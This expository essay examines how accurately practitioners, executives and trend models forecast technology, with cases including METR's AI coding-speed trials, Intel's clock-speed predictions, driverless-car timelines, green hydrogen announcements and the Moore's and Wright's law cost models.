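Relying on the outside view would not have corrected the forecasts, because they were in line with earlier results. Previous experiments had found that AI made coding tasks 21% or 56% faster, but they used artificial, easier tasks. In one, developers wrote a very basic web server, a job unlike most software work and probably in the AI model's training data. Studies in real workplaces had found gains of 14–51%, but they counted lines of code or completed contributions, which can increase without developers getting more done.

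After the trial, having done about half of their tasks with AI and half without, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They had revised their original forecast by only four points, although it was off by 43. Nobody does the same task twice, once each way, so a developer never sees how long a task would have taken under the other condition. Experience corrects a mistaken belief only if the person can see the mistake. A practitioner who forecasts the next few years from her experience with a tool may therefore start from a wrong estimate of what it does today.

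The result applies to the developers and tools tested. Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed, many of them specific to large, mature projects whose developers already know the code. They warned that the trial did not show that AI is useless elsewhere, and that later models might well speed up the same developers.

### Why the follow-up gave no reliable figure

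In August 2025, METR began a larger experiment to see how much the effect had changed, with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that the results were too unreliable to answer the question. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten returning developers (between 38% less and 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (between 15% less and 9% more), so both ranges include no effect.

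The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because a coin flip would force them to do about half their tasks without it. One compared this to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

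Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but doesn't affect the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer leaves half of the sped-up tasks out of the experiment, only a third of the remaining tasks benefit, and the measured saving falls to about 17%. METR therefore thinks its figures are probably a lower bound on the real gain.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more people. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was running, and could not say how long any one task had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

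METR believes that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. It bases this largely on conversations with developers, some of whom reported very large gains, but the first trial had shown how unreliable such reports can be. Developers' confidence in the tools also damaged the experiment that could have tested whether that confidence was justified. Their unwillingness to go back to working without AI is evidence that they value it, but they may prefer it because it makes the work less tedious, whether or not they finish sooner.

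### From code to released software

Practitioners who judge their own speed accurately can still forecast badly, because they usually see only one stage of a longer process. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood quotes an MIT economist who had heard that developers "can do in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day". Even if that is right, it may not lead to much more new software, because writing code is only one stage of producing it.

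That economist, Mert Demirer, has measured how much arrived. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools spanned three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write and edit code alongside the developer; and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

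Autocomplete raised commits (saved sets of code changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone, to 180%. The gains shrank at each stage from writing code to releasing it. Adopters of all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits, but they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

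Comparing 180% with 30% is slightly unfair. Eastwood points out that the researchers did not estimate how agents that work alone affect releases, because those agents cannot release software directly. The closest comparison is therefore 140% with 30%, still a very large drop.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the human work that follows coding, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. If the two have equal weight, we can write the output of a stage as (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3), where x is the code coming in and h is the human effort, and both start at 1. Tripling x while h stays the same raises output by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but output has a ceiling with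 any weights, as long as people still have to do part of the work.

The researchers also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose overall, by amounts that varied widely between marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. More of the new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Either they were of low quality or users need more time to discover them, and the data cannot show which.

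These results don't necessarily contradict METR's trial, because the two studies measured different things. METR timed experts on tasks fixed in advance, while Demirer and colleagues counted the output of a much wider range of developers, using tools up to 2026, and found that the less active developers gained most. Becker and colleagues had objected to counts like these because AI can inflate them, for example by splitting one job into several commits. The objection applies most to lines of code and commits, and less to releases. Demirer's team could not assign tools at random as METR did, so differences between adopters and others could still affect the results, though they found no such differences in the months before adoption. They also could not see software that companies write for their own use.

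A developer who reports a huge gain in coding may be right about the capability but still misjudge how much new software people will use. Tichy's experts seem to have made a similar mistake when they underestimated the problems of spreading an innovation. The 30% is not a permanent limit, since better models may take over more of the reviewing and testing.

### The certainty trough

So far practitioners have looked too confident, but a well-known idea in the sociology of science suggests that the people closest to a technology are often less sure of it than its keenest users. Donald MacKenzie developed this idea in research on nuclear missile guidance. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie 1998) argues that the pattern is more complicated than the common expectation that those closest to a technology trust it most.

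His idea can be drawn as a graph of uncertainty against distance from the making of the knowledge. The people who produce the knowledge are moderately uncertain, because they know how they arrived at it. Uncertainty dips, forming the trough, among people who rely on the technology and are committed to it but did not do the work themselves. It is highest among people who are hostile to the technology or committed to a rival. In the missile case, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a reading group's discussion of the work, places supporters of bomber aircraft in that last group. One was Barry Goldwater, who made the doubtful accuracy of missiles an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign.

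Goldwater's side of the graph is the closest thing here to evidence that people doubt advances from elsewhere, but it is weak evidence about practitioners because Goldwater was a politician. The reading group also objects that the graph mixes closeness with politics. How much a person doubted the missiles depended on which branch of the military they served in, whether they were running for office and how they thought the Cold War could be won. These factors don't fit on a single scale of closeness.

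Myanna Lahsen disputed what the graph shows about producers, concluding that they are not always the best judges of how accurate their work is. She observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with, and found that the modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify the shortcomings of their own models. She also found it hard to separate producers from users, because people at several sites contribute to a model.

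The two cases differ in how easily producers can find out that they are wrong. Yearley (2009), in *Sociology and Climate Change after Kyoto*, explains that modellers cannot wait for the future to test a projection, and that testing a model against the past is a weak check because they used knowledge of the past to build it. METR's developers were in a similar position, since they never saw the same task done both ways. Working closely with a technology probably makes people cautious when they see it fail, and can leave them overconfident when they don't.

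*Experts' and Novices' Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines* gives MacKenzie some indirect support. In its survey of historians, doctors, physicists and psychologists, novices believed more strongly than experts that knowledge is certain (average scores of 2.9 and 2.5). But expertise explained only about 3% of the variation, and the gap between physicists (3.0) and historians (2.3) was larger than the gap between novices and experts. The survey also measured beliefs about knowledge in general, which may have little to do with how sure an engineer is about a particular machine.

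MacKenzie's claim is compatible with Tichy's, because a forecaster can be optimistic without being certain. The battery engineer may name an early date and admit that it could slip by three years. Tichy's most optimistic group, the top experts in business, may also have been closer to MacKenzie's committed users than to the people producing the knowledge. The METR trial fits MacKenzie's claim less well, because the machine-learning experts, many of whom built or studied such systems, expected a bigger gain than the developers who only used them. However, a forecast of a bigger gain is not necessarily more certain, and the published averages do not show how sure each forecaster was.

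## Executives: private information and reasons for optimism

When a battery engineer expects a better cell in eighteen months, the company's chief executive has to decide what to tell everyone else. She knows less than the engineer about why a layer in the cell cracks, but she knows how much the company will spend on the problem and can change that amount.

### What goes into a public forecast

An executive forecasting when her company will launch a product can draw on private knowledge of its budget and plans, which an outsider has to infer.

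The chief executive can also change the outcome. The engineer's plan had about a 51% chance of finishing on time. If she pays a second team to try a different design, with the same odds and independent luck, the chance that at least one team finishes on time is 1 − 0.49², or 76%. An analyst who knows only how long battery projects usually take will therefore be too pessimistic. The extra money helps less if both designs could fail for the same reason, and it doesn't help if there is no demand for the battery.

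An executive's public forecast also affects how investors, job candidates and regulators treat the company. Investors compare dates, so an executive who says 2029 may lose funding to a rival who says 2027, even if both privately expect 2029. Job candidates prefer a company that seems about to succeed, and regulators may hurry to write rules for a product they think is close. If the date is wrong, the embarrassment comes years later, when the executive may have left. Earnings forecasts create the opposite incentive. Investors find out within months whether a company has met them, so an executive has reason to promise slightly too little.

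Reviewers often score forecasts, targets and announcements as if they were the same thing. A forecast is what the speaker thinks will probably happen. A target is what the company is trying to achieve, and a company can sensibly set one that it has only a 30% chance of hitting. In an announcement, a company describes a planned project and gives its starting date, often before anyone has agreed to pay for it.

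In October 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 but might totally fail. This was a target rather than a forecast. He gave no odds, so the outcome could not show whether he had judged them well, and "intern" is vague enough that reviewers could disagree about whether OpenAI had succeeded. Companies can also make what sounds like a forecast and call it a target after missing it, so their original wording is the best evidence of what they meant.

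### Executives against analysts on company earnings

Executives and outside analysts are easier to compare on company earnings than on technology, because they forecast the same number for the same company and year, and the accounts later show who was closer. Trueman's *A Theoretical Investigation into the Relative Accuracy of Management and Analyst Earnings* reports that researchers had commonly found managers' forecasts to be at least as accurate as those analysts issued afterwards. This is odd, because the analysts could simply have copied the manager's number.

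Hutton, Lee and Shu (2012), in *Do Managers Always Know Better?*, compared managers' and analysts' forecasts of annual earnings per share and found that their relative accuracy depended on what drove the earnings. Analysts were more accurate when a company's fortunes moved with the wider economy, for instance with national output or energy costs. Managers were more accurate when earnings depended on their own decisions, which outsiders find hard to guess. This was the case in companies with unusually large inventories, idle capacity or losses, where managers must choose what to write off or close. The two groups did about equally well when a company's results moved with its industry, although people usually think of analysts as industry specialists.

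A later study, *Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), complicates this. It found that managers' accuracy relative to analysts rose by more than 6% in economic downturns, although one might expect analysts to gain when an event affects the whole economy. The study's explanation is that managers can better work out how a downturn will affect their own company. Predicting which customers will cancel their orders, for example, is a different skill from predicting the recession itself.

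For technology, these results suggest trusting executives most about what their own company will do next, such as when it will open a factory or ship a product that already works in the laboratory. They suggest trusting executives less about how many people will buy the product or what energy or credit will cost. Executives may have no advantage in forecasting where the whole industry is heading.

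The comparison with earnings forecasts holds only partly. An earnings forecast covers about a year of an existing business with a long record, while a technology forecast may cover ten years and concern something nobody has built. Managers can also nudge reported earnings towards their forecast, for example by delaying some spending until the next year, but they can't use accounting choices to make a technology work. Executives also control earnings more directly than technical progress, because they can decide to close a plant but can only decide to try to solve a technical problem.

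### Ranges that are too narrow

Executives can be too sure of their forecasts as well as wrong about the date. The best evidence of this overconfidence comes from Duke University's quarterly survey of finance chiefs at American companies. They give the return they expect from the S&P 500, an index of large American shares, over the next year. They also give a low figure, with a one-in-ten chance that the return will be lower, and a high figure, with a one-in-ten chance that it will be higher. If the group were well calibrated, the actual return would fall between the two figures 80% of the time.

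Ben-David, Graham and Harvey analysed more than 13,300 of these one-year return forecasts by finance chiefs, from 2001 to 2011, in *Managerial Miscalibration*. The actual return fell inside the forecast range only 36% of the time, and only 59% of the time even in the calmest quarters. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of actual one-year returns spanned 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the finance chiefs gave a range that wide.

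*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the data to 2018 and found that executives were not too optimistic on average, since the average forecast and the average return were both about 5%. They were still badly overconfident. The return fell inside their forecast range 31.5% of the time over the whole period, and only 24% of the time from late 2011 onwards.

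The finance chiefs learned little from their mistakes. After a miss they widened their next range by about 2 points on average, starting from 12.3 points. At that rate, they would have needed about 14 misses to reach a realistic width of some 40 points. But the adjustments shrank from 3 points after the first miss to zero by the ninth. Those who started with the narrowest ranges adjusted least.

Forecasting the stock market is different from forecasting technology, and finance chiefs have no special knowledge of the market. But Ben-David and colleagues also asked them about the returns on their own companies' projects. Those ranges were also too narrow, and the people who were overconfident about the market were overconfident about their own projects. This suggests that overconfidence depends more on the person than on the subject. Only 5–8% of those invited answered each survey, so the respondents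 may not be typical, but a separate study with 50 years of data found the same problem among Japanese chief executives.

Ben-David and colleagues mention one theory of how people who underestimate risk become chief executives. Suppose 100 managers each bet on a bold project with a one-in-five chance of success, while another 100 choose safe projects with modest results. About 20 of the bold managers will have spectacular successes, and many of the other 80 will lose their jobs. A board choosing a new chief executive will see the successes but not the odds. It will therefore tend to promote people who underestimate risk, even if this trait makes them worse at running a company.

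### Intel and the 10 GHz processor

In *The Future of Microprocessors* (1996), Albert Yu, who ran microprocessor products at Intel, forecast what the company's processors would be like in 2006. He predicted that they would have 350 million transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and run at 4 gigahertz (GHz), or 4 billion cycles per second. Intel's fastest chip in 1996 ran at 0.2 GHz.

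Intel's later forecasts of clock speed were much bolder. Miller (2000), in *Intels 30 nanometer(s) transistor*, reproduces a press release from December 2000 that promised 10 GHz within five to ten years. AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*, a list that Intel supplied to reviewers, gave the date as 2005. Six months after the press release, Intel (2001) said that a new transistor would allow speeds approaching 20 GHz in about 2007. IT World Canada reported that Pat Gelsinger, Intel's chief technology officer, then forecast 15 GHz desktop chips by 2010.

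| When Intel made the forecast | Year it referred to | Clock speed | Transistors per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 2006 | 4 GHz | 350 million |
| December 2000 | 2005–2010 | 10 GHz | over 400 million |
| June 2001 | about 2007 | nearly 20 GHz | 1 billion |
| 2002 | 2010 | 15 GHz | 1 billion |

In October 2004, Intel gave up its plan to make a 4 GHz Pentium 4 (Singer, 2004, *Intel Abandons 4GHz Pentium Plans*). Clock speeds had stalled, mainly because faster chips produced too much heat. The forecast had been 10 GHz by 2010 at the latest, but the record-breaking desktop processor that Intel (2024) announced reached 6.2 GHz.

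The transistor forecasts were much more accurate. By January 2007 the company had working prototypes with more than 400 million transistors in the two-core version and more than 800 million in the four-core version, according to Intel (2007). The same people had made both forecasts in one press release, but they were wrong by a wide margin about the other quantity. The company controlled how much it spent on factories that made smaller transistors, and that spending worked. It could not solve the heat problem at a price that desktop customers would pay.

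Intel knew that power was an obstacle. Yu's article lists it as an area "crying out for breakthrough thinking" and says that engineers would need new ways to carry heat out of the chip. His own speed forecast, made with that problem in mind, had the smallest error of the four.

Intel was selling the Pentium 4 on its clock speed, but salesmanship probably doesn't fully explain the mistake, because an outside reviewer reached the same figure. The previous design had gone from 150 MHz to around 1.3 GHz, nearly nine times as fast, and AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* assumed that the Pentium 4's design would improve on a similar scale, reaching 8–10 GHz within five years. The reviewer had seen Intel's material, so his forecast was not fully independent, but he had worked out for himself why it seemed reasonable, and both he and Intel trusted a trend that had held for years.

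### Driverless cars

Executives' errors about driverless cars followed a clearer pattern, in that they kept predicting the cars were about five years away. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, promised self-driving cars for everyone in five years. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, made a similar prediction in 2014, and in 2015 Google said that its finished product was five years away. In 2016 MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* described this pattern but was somewhat more optimistic because large carmakers, which knew how to mass-produce cars and had the most to lose, were now naming dates too.

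The carmakers did no better. Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, said in 2016 that the company would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021, and PlasticsToday reports that Honda, Volvo, Daimler and others were aiming for dates between 2018 and 2025. IEEE Spectrum reports that Nissan and Toyota had promised self-driving cars for 2020. John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote in 2016 that most of its trips would be in fully autonomous cars within five years. Gizmodo's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* looked back at several of these forecasts, including the one by Fields, who had since left Ford, and found that none had come true.

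If forecasters learn as time passes, the wait they predict should shrink by about a year every year. The predicted wait was five years in both 2012 and 2016. The forecasters were different people at different companies, but they were watching the same technology and could read each other's predicted dates.

Tesla set nearer dates, which slipped repeatedly. In 2015 Musk said that its cars would drive themselves in 2017. In 2019 he was "certain" that they would drive without human help in a variety of conditions by the beginning of 2020, and predicted that an owner would be able to sleep at the wheel by the end of that year. Business Insider reported in 2020 that Tesla had missed the first two deadlines. If "certain" means a probability of 100%, his forecast for the beginning of 2020 gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. Musk was also talking to customers. According to Gizmodo, he warned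 in 2019 that buying any car except a fully self-driving Tesla would be "financially insane".

By late 2026, driverless cars were common in some American cities. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company found that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But in November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide.

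The executives were right that software could drive a car, but wrong about when and how widely. Google's 2015 forecast looks best, since Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, though only in a small area. Brin's forecast of a car available to everyone was nine years overdue in 2026 and still had not come true. A carmaker can decide to leave out the steering wheel, but this is useless until the software works, and the companies that named dates didn't know how long the software would take.

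### Announced hydrogen projects

Company announcements about green hydrogen are a better sample than famous quotations, because nearly all of them are on record. Companies make green hydrogen by splitting water with renewable electricity, in machines called electrolysers. Supporters hope it will replace fossil fuels in steelmaking, shipping and other industries that are hard to run directly on electricity.

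Odenweller and Ueckerdt, in *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, used yearly versions of a public database to track 190 projects that developers had said would start in 2023. By 2021 developers had announced 4.3 gigawatts (GW) of new electrolyser capacity for 2023. That figure fell to 2.6 GW a year later and 1.0 GW by 2023. Only 0.3 GW, or 7% of the original total, started on time. Of the capacity announced for 2022, 6% started on time.

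Of the rest of the capacity that developers had announced by 2021, 86% was delayed and 14% disappeared from the database. The most useful warning sign was the lack of a final investment decision, the point at which a company commits the money. Projects without one by 2021 or 2022 never started on time in 2023. Even among projects that in 2022 had a final decision or were under construction, only 8% of capacity was ready on schedule.

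These were announcements, not forecasts, so the 93% failure rate doesn't mean that executives' private expectations were equally wrong. A developer may announce a project to attract a partner or a subsidy, and expect to drop it if neither appears. Announcing costs little, and staying quiet may leave the subsidy to someone else. Still, governments and analysts add up announced projects by date to estimate future supply, and the totals look like forecasts.

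The reasons for the delays fit the earnings results. Odenweller and Ueckerdt blame rising equipment and financing costs, a shortage of customers willing to sign contracts for expensive hydrogen, and slow subsidies and regulation, none of which an individual developer controls. The pandemic's effects on supply chains, the European energy crisis and rising interest rates also made 2022 and 2023 unusually bad years. But projects were no more punctual after conditions improved. In data from 2025, only 0.5 GW of the 12.5 GW that developers had announced a year earlier started on time, or 4%, according to IT:U's *Hydrogen project evaluation*.

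Experience with a technology seems to help developers forecast more accurately. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that more than half of planned electrolyser capacity will start later than developers said, compared with 20% for projects that make hydrogen from fossil fuels and capture the carbon. The IEA's explanation, in *Only a small fraction of the total project pipeline can realistically start*, is that large carbon-capture projects have been running for years, while nobody had built electrolysers on the planned scale before.

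Installed electrolyser capacity still doubled in 2025 to more than 4 GW, according to the IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026*. But developers' plans for 2030 have shrunk to 27 million tonnes of low-emissions hydrogen a year, and the agency counts only a little over 6 million tonnes from projects that have committed money or have a strong chance of starting by then. Anyone who had relied on announcements would have expected several times more growth than is happening.

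### What AI companies' leaders said

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, so by September 2025 at the latest. The LessWrong user jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions on the forum every year, judged this "false in the relevant sense". Readers then argued about what he had meant. Some took him to mean lines of code, but a short script can produce millions of worthless lines. Others preferred to count code that large companies put to use, or the share of economically useful code. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), a compilation, cites later estimates of 25–30% at major companies.

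The forecast was true of his own company a year after the deadline. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). If the share first passed 90% that month, a forecast with a lead time of six months came true a year late. A window of 30% of the lead time would have allowed an error of less than two months.

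Amodei was wrong about the date and, for the industry as a whole, probably wrong about the level. But he was right about where his own company was heading. A reader of jessicata's list pointed out that Anthropic has extra reasons to use its own product and the lowest barrier to doing so. Hutton and colleagues would predict something similar, since an executive knows most about what his own staff will do. The error came from describing the rest of the world as if it would soon behave like Anthropic.

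Musk's dates for AI have moved less than his dates for cars. In 2020 he expected AI "vastly smarter" than people within five years, according to Keenable, and in 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. Both statements pointed to 2025. jessicata marked the second "mostly false", noting that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". Reviewers are likely to disagree about whether he was right when that deadline passes at the end of 2026, because "anything" could mean at least one task, a standard chess programs met decades ago, or every task, which is much harder.

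OpenAI, on the other hand, was too cautious in forecasting what AI could do in research. In 2025 it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026, but AI systems settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics in 2026.

These executives have less control over what happens to jobs, and they have changed their forecasts about them. In June 2025 Altman warned that AI put entry-level jobs at serious risk. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in May 2026 he said he had been "pretty wrong" and had expected more of those jobs to have disappeared by then. Amodei had said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but by May 2026 he was arguing that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and become far more productive.

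Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a calmer forecast may have suited investors better. The timing doesn't prove a motive, because the evidence had changed too. Researchers at Yale had found no significant shift in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT appeared. Commercial interests also don't always push executives who sell AI in the same direction. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI business, has said that AI could automate most white-collar work within 18 months, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia believes that it will not affect the number of jobs.

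### Cautious executives and missing cases

Executives can also be far too pessimistic, even about their own products. When Intel was designing the Pentium processor, it expected to sell about 3 million in 1995. According to the figures Yu cites, it shipped close to 60 million, and he admits that the company had usually underestimated demand. Steve Ballmer's dismissal of the iPhone is better known, but he was judging a rival's product.

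Lists of bad forecasts rarely include ones that were too pessimistic. Keenable's list contains 44 missed deadlines from 30 people, and only two of the 44 were too pessimistic. That ratio is weak evidence that forecasters are optimists, because a forecast enters the list only if its deadline has passed without the event. Suppose executives made 1,000 forecasts, and 400 of the predicted events came early, 300 on time and 300 late. A list of missed deadlines would include only the 300 late ones, so every executive on it would look like an optimist.

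A second, earlier filter is that people who expect little change over the next year seldom give interviews about it. jessicata found that most of the predictions she had collected about 2025 overestimated AI, but she warned that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect striking progress.

Yu's article is a rare case of an executive publishing a whole set of old forecasts next to the results. In 1989, Intel predicted six features of its 1996 processors. Its forecasts were too high for the number of transistors and the size of the chip, exactly right for the width of the circuit lines, and too low for clock speed and two other measures of performance. On those two measures, the chips turned out four times as fast as forecast, an error that a company has little reason to hide.

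## Trend models: how they forecast and when they fail

Intel forecast both transistor counts and clock speeds by extending past trends, and only the transistor trend held. Anyone with the published figures could have made the same two forecasts. An outside analyst with a trend model extends the trends using a formula, which also gives an estimate of how wrong the forecast is likely to be. Intel's press release did not include such an estimate.

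### Two formulas

Most trend forecasts of technology use one of two laws. Researchers usually test these laws on the inflation-adjusted cost of a fixed unit, such as a watt of solar capacity.

In the general form of Moore's law, cost changes by a roughly constant percentage each year. Analysts work with the natural logarithm of cost, because equal percentage changes in cost are equal steps in its logarithm. The law is then

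log c(t) = log c(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where c(t) is the cost in year t. The drift, μ, is the average yearly step, and it is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The noise, n(t), is a random amount that differs from year to year and averages zero. Its typical size is s, its standard deviation. With a drift of −0.10, cost in a typical year is e^(−0.10), or 0.905, times the cost a year earlier, a fall of about 9.5%.

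To forecast t years ahead, the analyst starts from the latest cost and adds the average past yearly step t times. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, recommend this over the more traditional method of fitting a straight line through all the past points. If a shortage raises this year's cost by 20%, the line puts next year's forecast back on the old trend, while the step method starts from the higher cost. The step method gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the next few years.

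Wright's law takes its name from Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aircraft in 1936. It ties cost to production and not to the calendar:

cost = B × x^(−w)

An experience curve gives unit cost as Bx^(−w), where x is cumulative production (all the units made so far), B is the cost when x is 1, and w sets how fast cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so if w is 0.32, cost falls by 20% per doubling. For solar panels, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate w at 0.38, a fall of 23% per doubling. The curve also fits older products, including Ford's Model T for part of its history, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010). The usual explanation is that people find cheaper ways to make a thing by making a lot of it.

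### How the uncertainty grows

Suppose an analyst uses Moore's law to forecast t years ahead. Each of those years adds an independent random shock with variance s², which can make the forecast wrong. The variances add up, so the shocks contribute s² × t to the variance of the forecast error.

It can also go wrong because the analyst has to estimate the drift. An average of m steps has a variance of s²/m. The forecast uses that average t times over, which multiplies any mistake in it by t and the variance by t². The contribution is s² × t²/m. Future shocks are independent of the past ones that went into the average, so we can add the two contributions:

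error variance = s² × (t + t²/m)

If a technology's log cost has a drift of −0.10 a year and noise of 0.15, estimated from 20 past steps, the model forecasts a fall of 1.0 in log cost over ten years. Since e^(−1.0) is 0.37, the central forecast is 37% of today's cost. The error variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 100/20), or about 0.34, which gives a standard deviation of 0.58. The range within one standard deviation is e^(−1.58) to e^(−0.42), or about 21% to 66% of today's cost. If the model is right, the cost has about a two-in-three chance of landing in this range and a 4% chance of being higher than it is today.

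More data narrows the range only by reducing uncertainty about the drift, which accounts for 5 of the 15 in the brackets. The other 10 comes from future shocks, which past data cannot reduce. With only five past steps, the total in the brackets would be 30, and the range would widen to 16–84%. When the forecast looks further ahead than the data go back, uncertainty about the drift adds more to the total than future shocks do.

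Farmer and Lafond found that squared errors were about twice as large as this formula implies, because good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones. Their corrected formula widens the range in the example to about 17–80% and raises the chance of a higher cost than today's to about 10%. This range is still based on the technology's own record, whereas the finance chiefs' ranges reflected how confident they felt.

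### Coal, nuclear power and solar panels

Farmer and Lafond begin with three energy sources. After inflation, the price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Nuclear electricity has become two or three times more expensive since the first commercial plants. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell from $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013, a drop by a factor of about 2,330. These prices aren't directly comparable, because solar panels are only part of a solar plant and coal is only the fuel, but their trends clearly differ.

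To test whether cost trends continue, Farmer and Lafond collected the cost records of 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer memory, beer and milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. In each backtest they used six years of costs, or five yearly changes, to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this from every possible starting year, making 6,391 forecasts.

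The errors grew with lead time as the formula predicts, and the pattern held across 20 lead times, which is good evidence for the formula. The match in overall size is weaker evidence, because Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of their correction to fit these same errors. The 6,391 forecasts also overlap heavily, and a technology with 40 years of data supplies hundreds of them. Treating them as independent would repeat the problem with the RAND panel's 61 forecasts. Farmer and Lafond avoided this by simulating many datasets with the same overlaps and comparing the real errors with the simulated ones.

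At longer lead times, progress was slightly slower than forecast. This bias is not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead, and data quickly become scarce beyond that, but it is in the same direction as the optimism of executives and top-rated experts.

Technologies that improve faster are harder to forecast. Transistors had a drift of −0.50 and noise of 0.24, while milk had a drift of −0.02 and noise of 0.02. A forecast that extends a fast trend should therefore give a wider range than one that extends a slow trend.

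### Time or production

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind. According to their error model, forecasts are typically off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so accuracy depends more on the technology being forecast than on the formula used.

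One of the six formulas combined time and cumulative production. It fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. A formula with more adjustable parameters can fit more closely the chance variations in past data, which won't recur.

The two laws score alike because they are effectively equivalent for most technologies. If cumulative production x grows steadily, so that log x rises by g each year, Wright's law lowers log cost by w × g each year, a constant drift like the one in Moore's law. In Lafond and colleagues' figures for solar panels, log cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year and w was 0.380, which implies a drift of −0.121, the same as the drift they measured directly. Cumulative production usually grows smoothly even when yearly output jumps around, because it is a running total.

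Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when growth in production changes. If the growth of solar production fell to 0.10 a year, Wright's law would give a drift of only −0.038, and the forecast price of panels after ten years would be 68% of today's. Under Moore's law, it would still be 30%.

The backtests also gave Wright's law an advantage, because the researchers used the actual production figures for later years, which no forecaster would have had. Even so, it was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law. Anyone who needs to predict when a technology will reach a given cost may as well use Moore's law. A government deciding whether to subsidise a technology needs Wright's law, because Moore's law predicts the same costs whatever the government does. But the subsidy will lower costs only if increased production causes costs to fall, and Lafond and colleagues warn that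 researchers have not established this. Some of the correlation probably exists because cheaper products sell better.

### Four green technologies

In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues applied Wright's law, with error ranges, to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, and backtested it from a series of past dates. For solar, wind and batteries, most of the later costs fell inside the 95% range. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate because the record was short and volatile, but their ranges were wide enough to reflect this. As in the earlier tests, the backtests used the actual later production figures.

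Way and colleagues compare these results with those of the large energy-economy models that inform climate policy. Nine modelling teams had produced 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year. Over ten years, a 2.6% annual fall would leave costs at 77% of their starting level, compared with 20% for a 15% annual fall.

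Many of these models also contain Wright's law, but the modellers added limits by hand, such as a cap on how fast solar power could spread and a floor below which its cost could not fall. Without such limits, the models, which pick the cheapest energy mix with foresight, would switch to solar implausibly fast. The modellers also called their results projections under a given policy, not forecasts. But the real cost of solar fell below one floor after another, and every limit made the results more pessimistic. Similarly, Carbone and colleagues found in 1983 that experts' revisions made quantitative forecasts less accurate.

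### Physical limits

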